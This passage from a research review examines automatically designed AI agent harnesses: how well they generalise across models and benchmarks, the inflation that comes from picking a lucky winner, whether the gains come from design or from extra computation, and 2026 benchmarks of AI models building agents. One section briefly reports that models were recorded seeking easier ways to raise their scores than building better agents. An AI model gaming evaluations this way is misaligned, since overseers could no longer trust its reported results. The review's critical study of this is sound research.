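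TransHarness's own lead is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for its 3.2-point gain runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 8.8. Its other tests provide better evidence. Xia, Wang and colleagues tested three models on both DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, running a separate search for each combination of model and harness. Each model ran in its developer's own harness and in a simple harness, which was different for each benchmark. All twelve scores rose, by 1.1 to 7.9 points, which would be unlikely if the method did nothing.

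The number of tasks used for learning may also matter. TransHarness lowered the DeepSWE score by 3.2 points when it learned from 25 tasks and by 2.4 with 50, but raised it by 1.2 with 75 and by 3.2 with 100. Each figure comes from a single evolved harness, so the exact turning point is unreliable.

*RRSI*, *TransHarness* and *Harmony Harness* each report that their own method performed best, but the researchers ran the competing methods themselves. They probably understood their own method better than the competing ones and knew what kind of transfer they wanted it to achieve. A benchmark run by an independent group, with new tasks each time, would give a more reliable ranking.

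### Changing the model

A new model can change which design is best, even on the same tasks. Hu and colleagues took the three agents with the highest test scores on the ARC grid puzzles using GPT-3.5, and ran them with three other models from 2024.

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-designed agent for that model | 8.0 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
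| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

Of the three discovered agents, the one that scored highest with GPT-3.5 scored lowest with every other model, and with both Claude models it scored slightly below Self-Refine. The Dynamic Memory and Refinement Agent, which ranked third with GPT-3.5, beat the best hand-designed agent with every model.

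The three GPT-3.5 scores are so close that their order could be luck, and choosing the agents by test score inflated the scores in the first column. But with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the top two were 8.6 points apart, or about five of the 60 puzzles. An engineer who had picked the top-scoring design with GPT-3.5 and then switched models would have missed the better one.

Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 needed an elaborate feedback stage because it was worse at judging and refining answers, while stronger models did better with simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement. The line of code that scrambles the Structured Feedback agent's comments may also explain the difference, since it would hurt performance most with a model that could have made good use of the original comments. Nobody has tested either explanation.

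The results for self-editing coding agents are more encouraging. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements carried over to other models, another benchmark, and programming languages not used in the search. Wang, Piękos and colleagues evolved an agent with GPT-5-mini in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, then ran it with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of software bugs from the same source as the search tasks. It matched the best human-designed agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had checked. However, the Darwin Gödel Machine started from a very basic agent, and one of its improvements, the ability to edit part of a file instead of rewriting all of it, would help almost any model.

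*Mendel Gödel Machine* reports an even higher score. Its search produced a harness that raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, from 50.8% to 93.3% on the Polyglot programming exercises. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9% with the same harness. The harness therefore works with a second model, but how much it helps that model depends on what DeepSeek-V4-Pro would score with the starting harness.

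*HarnessCompass* (2026) tested a harness evolved with GPT-5.4 on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet scored 70.0% with the starting harness, which gave it only a command line, and 73.8% with the evolved one. It gained 8.0 points on the tasks that had guided the search and 3.4 on the rest. The search did not use Sonnet, so the larger gain on those tasks suggests that the harness contains some help specific to them. However, they were only about a tenth of the total, and the difference could be noise.

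Gains can also shrink when the new model is much weaker. Xia, Han and colleagues took the coding harness that RRSI had evolved with Gemini 3.5 Flash and ran it with the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The harness had raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on Terminal-Bench by 14.1 points, but it raised Flash Lite's by only 3.4, from 11.2% to 14.6%. A checking step, for example, has little effect when the model can't correct the errors it finds.

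In *VeRO*, a test of how well coding agents improve other agents, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) list "fragile cross-model generalization" among the main limitations they found over 105 runs. They also found that the coding agents rewrote prompts much more often than they changed the architecture. This may partly explain the fragility, because a prompt instruction often corrects a habit of one particular model and may not help another.

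### What makes a design general

Some parts of a harness deal with problems that nearly every agent has. Code that selects what goes into the context window is useful for most long tasks, a sensible retry helps when a command fails, and a final check can catch task requirements that the finished file doesn't meet. Other parts encode facts about one benchmark, such as the headings that a grader rewards, or correct one model's habits. For example, the edit that made MiniMax M2.5 create its output file early solved a problem that a more decisive model might not have.

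How the search expresses an idea can determine whether it is general or specific. Xia, Wang and colleagues took TransHarness's advice on what to check and replaced it with fixed corrections on the same topics. The triggers stayed the same, but the score on DeepSWE fell from 76.4 to 65.5, well below the starting harness. In one case, a draft rule required the agent to run the existing tests and fix any failures. That suits a task where the agent caused every failure, but elsewhere it leads the agent to change unrelated code. Under the revised rule, the agent repairs failures that its own changes caused and reports the others.

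A search can also encourage generality through its choice of tasks. The method in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws each batch of tasks from five benchmarks in different fields, so an edit that exploits one benchmark's marking scheme has to avoid harming performance on the other four. This makes the search harder, because a check that helps with legal tasks might do nothing for a programming task.

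The tests support only a fairly narrow claim that discovered designs generalize. The designs often help on tasks similar to those used in the search, and they can help a new model, particularly when the alternative is a minimal harness. Carefully restricted searches that started from a reasonable harness and a strong model have also produced gains of roughly 2 to 5 points on new benchmarks in the same field. Hu and colleagues claim more broadly that discovered agents remain superior across domains and models, but this doesn't fit their own results on GPQA or the Structured Feedback agent's results with Claude. Anyone adopting a discovered design should therefore compare it with their existing harness on their own tasks and model, counting both the tasks it newly solves and those it newly fails.

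## Do the gains come from better architecture or from more computation?

The highest-scoring agent from a search can outscore a hand-designed one because its design is better, because it uses more computation, or because it had the luckiest score of the agents tried. More than one of these reasons may apply. For example, Hu and colleagues' best agent on the ARC grid puzzles makes up to 41 model calls per puzzle, and it was also the top scorer among 25 candidates. The reasons matter when deciding whether to run a search, because drawing more samples from a simple agent also uses more computation but requires no design work, and gains from luck disappear on the next set of questions.

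### Lucky selection

Suppose a search produces 30 agents that would each get exactly half of all possible questions right, and scores each one independently on 128 questions. The highest of 30 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.04 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winner's expected score is

$$0.5 + 2.04\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{128}} \approx 0.59$$

The search appears to have gained 9 points, although no agent is better than any other.

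If the agents differ in true accuracy, the search will tend to pick a better-than-average one, but the winner's score will still exaggerate its lead. For example, if the agents' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner will appear about 11 points better than the average agent but will actually be only about 3.5 points better.

A fresh test set removes the inflation because the winner's luck was specific to the questions that guided the search. On new questions, its luck is as likely to be bad as good, so its expected score is its true accuracy, which is 50% in the first example. This only works if researchers choose the agent before they see any test scores. If a mediocre agent won the search by luck, the test will give an unbiased estimate of its accuracy but won't identify a better agent.

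*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) shows how severe this problem can be with small sets of questions. It compares Meta Agent Search and ShinkaEvolve, another method that evolves code, with a search that writes every agent independently. The questions came from AIME, an American maths competition with 30 questions a year. With 30 agents and 30 questions, the calculation above gives an inflation of about 19 points. The agents from all three searches were much less accurate on the test questions, and did worse there than a hand-written majority vote over five or ten answers. The test questions were probably harder, but the majority vote lost only about 5%, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop. The search that wrote every agent independently seemed to do best of the three.

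### Does the designer learn from its earlier agents?

Independent sampling is a useful comparison because it uses the same designer and the same number of tests, but the designer can't learn from its earlier attempts. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, made this comparison on Hu and colleagues' four question-answering benchmarks. They also used the same models, and each search produced 30 agents. They varied only which earlier agents the designer could see:

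- **Cumulative:** all earlier agents and their scores, as in Meta Agent Search.
- **Parallel:** only the seven hand-designed seed agents, so the designer never sees its own earlier work.
- **Evolutionary:** the seven agents with the highest scores so far.

The search used 128 questions and the test of the winning agent used 200, except on GPQA, where the numbers were 32 and 160. The table gives the winning agent's average test score over three runs. The seed agent in the first column is the one that scored best on the search questions.

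| Benchmark | Best seed agent | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM (school maths) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The designer did worse on all four benchmarks when it was shown all its earlier agents than when it was shown none. Most of the difference comes from MGSM, and the average gap on the other three is only 1.3 points. But even a tie, which *Weak-for-Strong* found, would be a problem for Meta Agent Search, because it would mean that the archive of earlier agents doesn't help.

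When given the cumulative archive, the designer seems to have produced many agents that barely worked. On the MGSM search questions, the best 15 of the 30 agents averaged 22.4% with the archive and 39.8% without it. El and colleagues don't establish why. The designer may have copied mistakes from weak agents, or its prompt may have become too long to use well.

They conclude that the evolutionary approach works best, and it did work best on the search questions. On the test questions, it scored 0.7 points below the parallel approach, a difference far too small to interpret with three runs. Selecting parents by score may be better than showing the designer everything, but these results don't show that it beats starting from scratch each time.

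The inflation also appears on MMLU, where the evolutionary search's winners averaged 76.6% on the search questions and 65.8% on the test questions. Luck alone could produce most of this drop if the agents were equally good and made independent errors. Their errors probably weren't independent, so the search questions may also have been easier than the test questions.

The agents from all three searches still beat the best seed agent on fresh questions, by 3.2 to 6.9 points on average. Lucky selection therefore can't explain the whole gain, but the new agents also cost more to run than the seeds.

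A designer could also keep several agents instead of picking one winner, and send each question to the most suitable agent. This requires agents with different strengths. El and colleagues measured this by computing the cosine similarity between agents' lists of scores on the search questions, which is 1 when two agents solve exactly the same questions. They found that the agents mostly behaved alike, and that the evolutionary approach made them even more alike.

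The paper acknowledges that the measure overstates the similarity of accurate agents. Two agents that are each right 80% of the time have a similarity of about 0.8 even if their errors are independent. However, a second measure of similarity showed the same pattern.

On average, at least one of the 90 agents from the three parallel runs answered correctly on 95.9% of the questions, though not necessarily the same agent each time. This need not contradict the point above, because with 90 attempts, a correct answer is likely even when each agent rarely finds it. If each agent had only a 3% chance of answering a question correctly and their attempts were independent, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them would succeed.

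### How many uses pay for a search?

A search costs money up front, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many times its result is used. Let the search cost C. The old agent costs c₀ per question and answers a fraction a₀ of questions correctly, and the new agent costs c₁ per question and answers a fraction a₁ correctly.

After n questions, the new agent has cost C + nc₁ in total and given na₁ correct answers. To give as many correct answers, the old agent would have to attempt na₁/a₀ questions, at a cost of na₁c₀/a₀. The break-even point is where the two costs are equal:

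$$C + n c_1 = \frac{n a_1 c_0}{a_0} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{C}{a_1 c_0/a_0 - c_1}$$

The denominator is positive only if the new agent costs less per correct answer (c₁/a₁ < c₀/a₀). Otherwise there is no break-even point, however often people use the agent.

Suppose a search costs $30 and finds an agent that raises accuracy from 60% to 72%, and the old and new agents both cost one cent per question. The old agent would cost 1.2 cents to get as many correct answers as the new one gets for one cent. The new agent therefore saves 0.2 cents per question, and the search pays for itself after 15,000 questions. If the new agent costs 1.2 cents per question, both agents cost the same per correct answer, and the search never pays for itself.

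El and colleagues tested three kinds of search on four benchmarks. Only the parallel search produced agents that broke even, and only on DROP and MMLU, after about 15,000 questions. On MGSM, its agents never broke even, although their accuracy was about a third higher than the best seed agent's, so they must have cost at least a third more per question.

This calculation treats a wrong answer as wasted money and nothing more. It suits tasks where a program can check answers, so that people can discard the wrong ones and try other questions, and El and colleagues say as much. Often, though, each question needs one good answer. If a correct answer is worth v dollars, the search pays for itself after

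$$n = \frac{C}{(a_1 - a_0)v - (c_1 - c_0)}$$

questions. With a $300 search, the parallel search's 13.4-point gain on MGSM, an answer worth a dollar and an agent that costs an extra cent per question, n is about 2,400. An expensive agent can be a bargain when mistakes are costly. The calculation also counts the seed agents' design as free, which is fair for published methods but not for an agent that a company would have to pay engineers to build.

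### One agent playing every role

Most of the agents these searches find use the same model in several roles, such as solver, critic and judge. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* tests whether the roles need separate model calls with separate contexts. In the single-agent version, the whole workflow takes place in one conversation. At each step the harness appends the next role's instructions, and the model replies with the full conversation so far in its context. This can save money because the model can reuse stored calculations for earlier text.

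The experiment used GPT-4o-mini with workflows from AFlow and from OneFlow, the paper's own search method, which also penalises cost. The table shows the average score across six benchmarks of code, maths and question answering, and the total cost of running them.

| Method | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, five samples | 73.1 | $4.92 |
| AFlow, separate calls | 78.9 | $6.28 |
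| AFlow, one conversation | 77.7 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow, separate calls | 79.0 | $2.14 |
| OneFlow, one conversation | 79.4 | $1.71 |

A single conversation did about as well as separate calls and cost less. But the savings are partly theoretical, because the GPT-4o-mini costs assume ideal reuse of stored calculations. With Qwen-3 8B, where the researchers could measure time directly, a single conversation took about as long as separate calls.

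This result is evidence against using separate agents, but not against the workflow, because the single agent still follows the same sequence of steps that the search discovered. The table also contains some of the better evidence that gains come from design. OneFlow's workflows scored higher than self-consistency on all six benchmarks at less than half the total cost, so more computation can't explain their higher scores.

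The self-consistency baseline does look weak. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 37.7%, compared with 50.9% for a single chain of reasoning, so something probably went wrong with the vote. Without MATH, OneFlow with separate calls leads self-consistency by 3.9 points instead of 5.8, and it still costs less. Neither comparison includes the cost of the search.

### More agents and more tokens

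*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten benchmarks. All seven used GPT-4.1 and the same tools and were scored by the same rules, and each answered 3,302 questions three times. Five of the multi-agent systems follow a fixed procedure. The sixth, EvoAgent, develops its agents' prompts with an evolutionary method.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens compared with the single agent |
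|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1.00 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 |

The researchers limited the number of steps in each run of the underlying agent, but a system could run that agent many times, so the comparison doesn't hold total computation equal. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen might have done better with more tokens, but ChatEval and LLM-Debate had more tokens than the single agent and still did worse.

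Extra computation can lower accuracy when later steps replace correct answers. Fu and colleagues looked at 371 school maths problems on which ChatEval's first expert had given a clear numerical answer. By the end of the discussion, the system had corrected 6 wrong answers but changed 36 right answers to wrong ones.

The results for each benchmark suggest that EvoAgent's gain did not come from its 27% higher token use. About two thirds of its additional correct answers came from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where it scored 94.6% against the single agent's 78.3% while using a third fewer tokens. On MATH, it used three times as many tokens and scored 4.9 points lower. The BBH gain must therefore come from something in the prompts or procedure, although that could be as simple as a clearer answer format. Because so much of the total gain came from BBH, the overall ranking depends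 heavily on that one benchmark.

The ranking changed on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. Jarvis solved 46.7% of the tasks with 28% fewer tokens than the single agent, which solved 37.6%. EvoAgent solved 36.4% and used more than three times as many tokens as the single agent. With another model, Qwen3-32B, all six systems did worse than the single agent. Each GAIA result comes from one run, so small differences are weak evidence.

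Fu and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 inside Claude Code, which solved 66.7% of the GAIA tasks with about an eighth of the single agent's tokens. Claude Code had different execution limits and its own versions of the tools, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But more computation seems unlikely to explain the 29-point gain, because recorded token use was so much lower.

### Equal budgets

In a matched-compute comparison, both agents get the same budget of calls, tokens or dollars. Which unit is used can affect the result. For example, one long conversation may use more input tokens than several short calls but cost less, because the model reuses its stored calculations.

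Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and multi-agent systems the same limit on thinking tokens. They tested models from three families on questions that require several linked facts. The single agents did as well or better.

Their explanation relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing a message can't add information about its source. If one agent reads ten documents and passes a summary to another, the summary can't contain more information about the answer than the documents did, so a single agent that reads all ten has at least as much information. But the argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context. If a long context confuses the model, a good summary may help more than the full documents, and Tran and Kiela predict that multi-agent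 systems become competitive in that case.

Other matched comparisons mostly point the same way. *PACE* (2026) collects several of them. In 18 comparisons on software and command-line tasks with equal numbers of iterations, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average. Each comparison used only 20 tasks, so the average could easily be off by several points. In another comparison with about equal computation, debate scored 1.3 points higher than self-consistency. Mixture-of-agents, in which models combine one another's answers, scored 2.7 points higher.

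Equal budgets don't completely separate the effects of design and computation. Self-consistency gains less from each extra sample, until more samples stop helping. If another design keeps improving as its budget grows, its gain depends on both the design and the extra computation. A comparison at one budget can miss this, so it is better to run both agents at several budgets and see which scores higher at each.

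### A corpus of 28,568 workflows

In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains in this literature. They ran AFlow's search 1,701 times on logic puzzles and kept every workable design instead of only the winners. Dropping four puzzles that no workflow solved left them with 28,568 workflows for 26 puzzles. GPT-5.4 designed the workflows, which called the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. They report that accuracy rose from 0.100 for GPT-5.4 alone to 0.891 for the workflows on a puzzle about following directions written in ordinary language, and from 0.467 to 0.849 on a puzzle about reordering items with a stack.

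The comparison did not control for computation, since the baseline made one model call and a workflow could make up to 20. The workflows were also scored on the same 20 puzzles that guided each search, so luck could inflate the best score. If 20 equally good workflows each had a 50% chance of solving each puzzle, the top scorer would solve about 71% of them on average, by luck alone.

The paper calls 0.891 a mean, but elsewhere gives the mean of all 1,120 workflows on that puzzle as 0.561. The higher figure may be an average of the best workflow from each search. The stack puzzle results have the same discrepancy, with a mean of 0.508 across all workflows, barely above the baseline.

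The rise from 0.100 to 0.561 on the directions puzzle is probably real, because it is based on an average over all workflows, which selection can't inflate the way it inflates a winner's score. But extra calls could still explain the rise. On other puzzles, extra calls didn't help on average. In one Sudoku set, the average workflow scored 0.300, the same as a single call to GPT-5.4-nano, while a single call to GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.550.

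Comparisons between the workflows are more informative about architecture. Workflows in which agents take turns adding to a shared document averaged 0.23, compared with 0.18 for those that use debate, but the shared-document workflows cost nearly twice as much. Workflows in which a coordinator repeatedly directs several workers averaged only 0.16, although they cost almost as much as the shared-document ones ($0.24 against $0.25 per set of 20 puzzles). So the way agents are arranged seems to matter even when the cost is about the same.

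Even this is a correlation, because the designer chose when to use each arrangement, and workflows with a shared document may also have had better prompts. Cadet and colleagues found that workflows with longer prompts scored higher by a median of 0.118 on searches they had set aside for testing, almost as much as the 0.135 for a shared document. An engineer could probably get some of that gain by writing clearer instructions, without changing the architecture.

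### Tasks that need a workflow

Many of these benchmarks may be too easy for a workflow to help much. In *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) made existing tasks harder, partly by bundling several questions into one. The tasks covered documents, slides, charts, code, maths and finance. A model designed a workflow for each task, and the harness then ran it. The researchers report giving the single agents the same computing budget as the workflows.

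| Model | Single agent with tools | Workflow, before any training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 20.7% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.8% | 47.5% |

These are large gains at a matched budget, and no search had tuned the workflows that produced them. But bundled questions favour an approach that divides a task into parts, and both models are small. A small model is also likely to use its context poorly on a long, mixed task, and Tran and Kiela expect several agents to become competitive when context is used poorly. A stronger model might handle the same bundle in one conversation, so the gain could shrink as models improve.

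## How well do current AI models build agents, and do they game the tests?

In most of the methods described so far, people wrote the search procedure. A simpler arrangement is to give a general coding agent, such as Claude Code, a workspace, a way to test its designs and a deadline. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how well AI models build agents this way. Some of the researchers also recorded cases where a model looked for ways to raise its score that were easier than building a better agent.

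### The Meta-Agent Challenge

In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write agents for five kinds of task. Each coding agent could test the agent it wrote on development tasks and see which ones were solved. When time ran out, a separate program ran the finished agent on hidden test tasks.

| Domain | Development tasks | Hidden test tasks | Time | Model inside the agent |
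|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 60 from AIME 2022–23 | 60 from AIME 2024–25 | 12 hours | Qwen3-8B |
| Science | 591 from Humanity's Last Exam | 198 from GPQA | 12 hours | Qwen3-8B |
| Competitive programming | 732 from LiveCodeBench | 323 from LiveCodeBench | 12 hours | Qwen3-8B |
| Software bugs | 250 from SWE-bench Verified | 250 others, mostly from different repositories | 24 hours | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
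| Command line | Terminal-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 24 hours | Claude Haiku 4.5 |

The model inside the agent was fixed, so a designer couldn't raise its score by having its agent call a stronger model. Each designer made three separate attempts per domain. The table shows the average test scores in per cent. Where it lists two versions of a model, the first was used for the three reasoning domains and the second for the other two.

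| Designer | Maths | Science | Programming | Software bugs | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.3 | 59.7 | 55.5 | 63.7 | 32.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | – | 60.9 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.4 | 57.2 | 55.7 | 44.3 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.3 | 38.3 | 44.6 | 37.3 | 29.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 54.1 | 30.0 | 39.3 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | – | 24.5 | 18.3 |
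| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 29.6 | 26.6 | 29.3 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | – | – | 32.3 | 34.5 |
| GLM-5 / GLM-5.1 | 35.5 | 54.2 | 23.1 | 47.6 | 25.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.0 | 25.7 | 2.7 | – | – |
| MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7 | 30.6 | 36.3 | 26.0 | 0.4 | 4.5 |

Only 5 of the 39 averages beat the baseline, some of them barely. Opus 4.6 led by less than one question in maths and by 0.2 points in programming. The clearest successes are Sonnet 4.6 in maths and Opus 4.7 on the command line, where all three attempts beat all three baseline runs.

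Lu and colleagues conclude that meta agents rarely match human-engineered designs. In maths, science and programming, the meta agents may have done even worse than this suggests. Lu and colleagues label the baseline "human" in their results table, but they list hand-built frameworks, Terminus-2 and OpenHands, only for the other two domains. The baseline for these three therefore seems to be their "naive agent", a minimal program with a standard prompt, which they describe as a lower bound. If so, twelve hours of work usually produced an agent that did worse than asking the model the question directly.

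The table's baseline for the last two domains is Terminus-2, the stronger of the two frameworks. Two of the 18 averages beat Terminus-2, and four beat OpenHands.

A designer could have matched the naive agent by submitting something equally simple, so the low scores show that many designs made performance worse. The science agents designed by Kimi K2.5 averaged 25.7%, about what guessing would score on four-option questions, although the model they ran on, Qwen3-8B, scored 59.7% in the baseline. Several agents scored zero because they ran out of time without saving the answers they had already worked out. The science designers also had to tune their agents on a different, harder exam than the final test, so their development scores may have been a poor guide to their final scores.

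Results varied greatly between attempts. Opus 4.6's agents for fixing software bugs scored 60.0%, 51.2% and 21.6%. In a third of the 39 cases, the standard deviation across attempts was more than 10 points, while for the baselines it never exceeded 5.3. The baselines varied less because repeating one reruns the same program, while a designer produces a different program on each attempt. Users could reduce this variation by running several attempts and keeping the agent with the best development score. With 250 development tasks, a gap like that between 60.0% and 21.6% would be easy to see, but the design work would cost several times as much.

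### What the better designers did

Lu and colleagues measured how six features of the design process correlated with final scores. Designers that worked longer in total and left more time between tests scored higher, while the number of tests correlated only weakly with the score. These relationships may not be causal. A designer that gives up early will have both a short run and a poor agent, so making a weak designer wait longer between tests might not help.

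The best agents were simple. In the reasoning domains, they sampled several answers in parallel with varied prompts, took a majority vote, ran code where it helped and adjusted to the time available. None of the top agents used tree search or a planner that hands work to other agents. The designers did not have to invent these methods, because the instructions for the maths task suggested voting and code generation, along with more elaborate options such as tree search.

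For fixing software bugs and working at the command line, the best agents were short loops around a few tools. Before its first call to the model, the best bug-fixing agent Opus 4.7 built searches the code for the functions and classes named in the bug report. It blocks edits to test files, and it checks for empty changes and syntax errors before it finishes. It scored 65.2%, slightly above Terminus-2's average of 63.7%.

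Weaker designers often stopped at a minimal agent, or chose a poor approach early and spent the rest of their time fixing small errors in it. They also rarely tracked how much time they had left. Some of these problems may lessen quickly as models improve. On the command-line tasks, Opus 4.7 finished in 46% less time than Opus 4.6, and its agents scored 13 points higher.

### Improving an existing agent

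VeRO, the benchmark from Scale AI, tests how well a designer can improve a working agent, which is easier than building one from scratch. Ursekar and colleagues gave each designer an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini and let the designer run eight evaluations. They reported 105 runs in March 2026, and the later conference version adds 15 runs of GEPA, an existing method for optimising prompts.

The table shows a selection of the results, averaged over three runs. "VeRO agent" is the researchers' own simple coding agent.

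| Designer | GAIA | GPQA | MATH | TAU-Bench Retail | SimpleQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 7 | 60 | 87 | 38 | 61 | 50 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 58 | 88 | 43 | 65 | 53 |
| Claude Code with VeRO's tools, Sonnet 4.5 | 14 | 64 | 88 | 39 | 67 | 55 |
| VeRO agent, Sonnet 4.5 | 26 | 64 | 86 | 55 | 73 | 61 |
| VeRO agent, prompts and settings only, Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 60 | 88 | 42 | 69 | 54 |
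| GEPA, Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 58 | 86 | 38 | 66 | 54 |

Most of the gains were on GAIA, TAU-Bench Retail and SimpleQA, where agents have to search for information or operate a shop's customer service system. There was little or no gain on GPQA science and MATH. More testing didn't help, as scores on both stayed flat when Ursekar and colleagues tried budgets from 2 to 32 evaluations.

In its March post, Scale reports a 4.3-fold increase on GAIA, but the best run reached only 30%. The starting agent had no tools and scored 7%, which was easy to improve. GAIA also had no separate test set, so the same 87 tasks seem to have been used both to select the best version and to score it.

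The designers' changes were more varied at first, but after the first evaluation, over half of the attempts changed the prompt. Ursekar and colleagues suggest this is because designers go back to prompts when more ambitious changes fail. The more ambitious changes still seem worth making. The version that could change anything averaged 61%, while the version that could edit only prompts, tool descriptions and settings averaged 54%, as did GEPA, which edits the same parts.

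In a separate test on GAIA, FACTS and SimpleQA, the largest gains ranged from 10.5 to 13.3 points for a minimal agent and from 4.5 to 6.9 points for a more sophisticated one. One edit to the minimal agent added a tool that verifies answers in several steps. It raised the GAIA score by almost 6 points but lowered the SimpleQA score by 17.8, because simple factual questions don't need multi-step verification.

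Ursekar and colleagues also had Claude Code improve the open harness Terminus-KIRA on Terminal-Bench 2. The best of three runs raised the number of solved tasks from 27 to 33 out of 89. Another run fixed a bug that had caused 11 of the original 41 crashes, but its total stayed at 27 because its other changes broke as many tasks as it gained. The study used the same tasks to guide the design and to measure the result, and it ran each setting only once.

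VeRO has no human baseline, which Ursekar and colleagues list among its main limitations. It shows that AI designers can improve simple agents, but not how well they do so compared with a human engineer who has the same budget.

### Creating a harness and then evolving it

In *HarnessDev* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave six models a starting harness that runs but scores zero on every benchmark because it has no loop for carrying out a task. Each model first builds this into a complete harness, then revises its own harness using the results of test runs. The researchers measure success on 2,207 tasks and the number of tokens used.

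*HarnessDev* found that harnesses built by six AI models were far behind mature human-built ones on coding and search, but matched or beat them on writing and machine-learning experiments. Daniel Vaughan's summary of the paper gives the scores for Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the six models, running in the harnesses it had built.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.8's harness | Human-built reference |
|---|---|---|
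| SWE-Pro (software engineering) | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 52.4 | 92.2 |
| EQ-Bench3 (writing) | 84.6 | 83.7 |
| MLE-bench (share of competitions with a medal) | 32.9 | 24.0 |

Overall, Opus 4.8 scored 67.8 and the reference 86.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored about 55, and the weakest model scored 22.8. The reference's 86.2 is exactly the average of its scores on the benchmarks other than MLE-bench, so the overall figure seems to leave out MLE-bench, where the new harness did better.

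These scores also combine skill at building a harness with skill at solving the tasks, because the same model did both. When Gemini 3.1 Pro ran every harness instead, the SWE-Pro score of Opus's harness fell from 69.3% to 33.0%. Vaughan reads this as a sign that the harness was tuned to Opus. It could also mean that Gemini is worse than Opus at these tasks in any harness, and separating the two explanations would require Gemini's score in a good human-built harness. The web research score of Qwen 3.7 Max's harness rose from 32.3% to 49.9% when Gemini ran it.

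The evolution stage gives a cleaner comparison because it measures each harness against its own earlier version. The table shows the change in points after ten rounds.

| Designer | Tasks it could see | Hidden tasks, run by the designer | Hidden tasks, run by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +13.9 | +1.4 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +13.4 | +3.2 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | +5.9 | +3.8 | −10.3 |
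| Opus 4.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 | +2.7 |

Qwen's gain on the visible tasks shrank by about nine tenths on the hidden ones. Opus improved the least on the visible tasks but the most on the hidden ones. The models were also poor at picking their best version, since only two of the nine they declared final matched their best performance on hidden tasks.

Unlike the designers in VeRO, these models mostly changed the program's structure. Of 64 revisions, 58 altered the control flow. But 17 of the 18 coding harnesses did not save their progress at regular intervals, an omission similar to the one that led to zero scores in the Meta-Agent Challenge.

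Models could fail at building agents because they choose a bad design or because they program a good one badly. *Doc2Harness* (2026) separates the two by giving the model a written specification of the harness to build, then checking the result with several hundred tests.

### Results with newer models

Newer designers have come closer to human-built harnesses. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models improve a minimal harness whose only tools ran commands and submitted the final answer. Each model had to produce a single harness for search, office work and general agent tasks. The models could test their harnesses on 160 tasks, and the researchers scored the final versions on 448 others.

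| Designer | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (minimal harness) | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Human engineers | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

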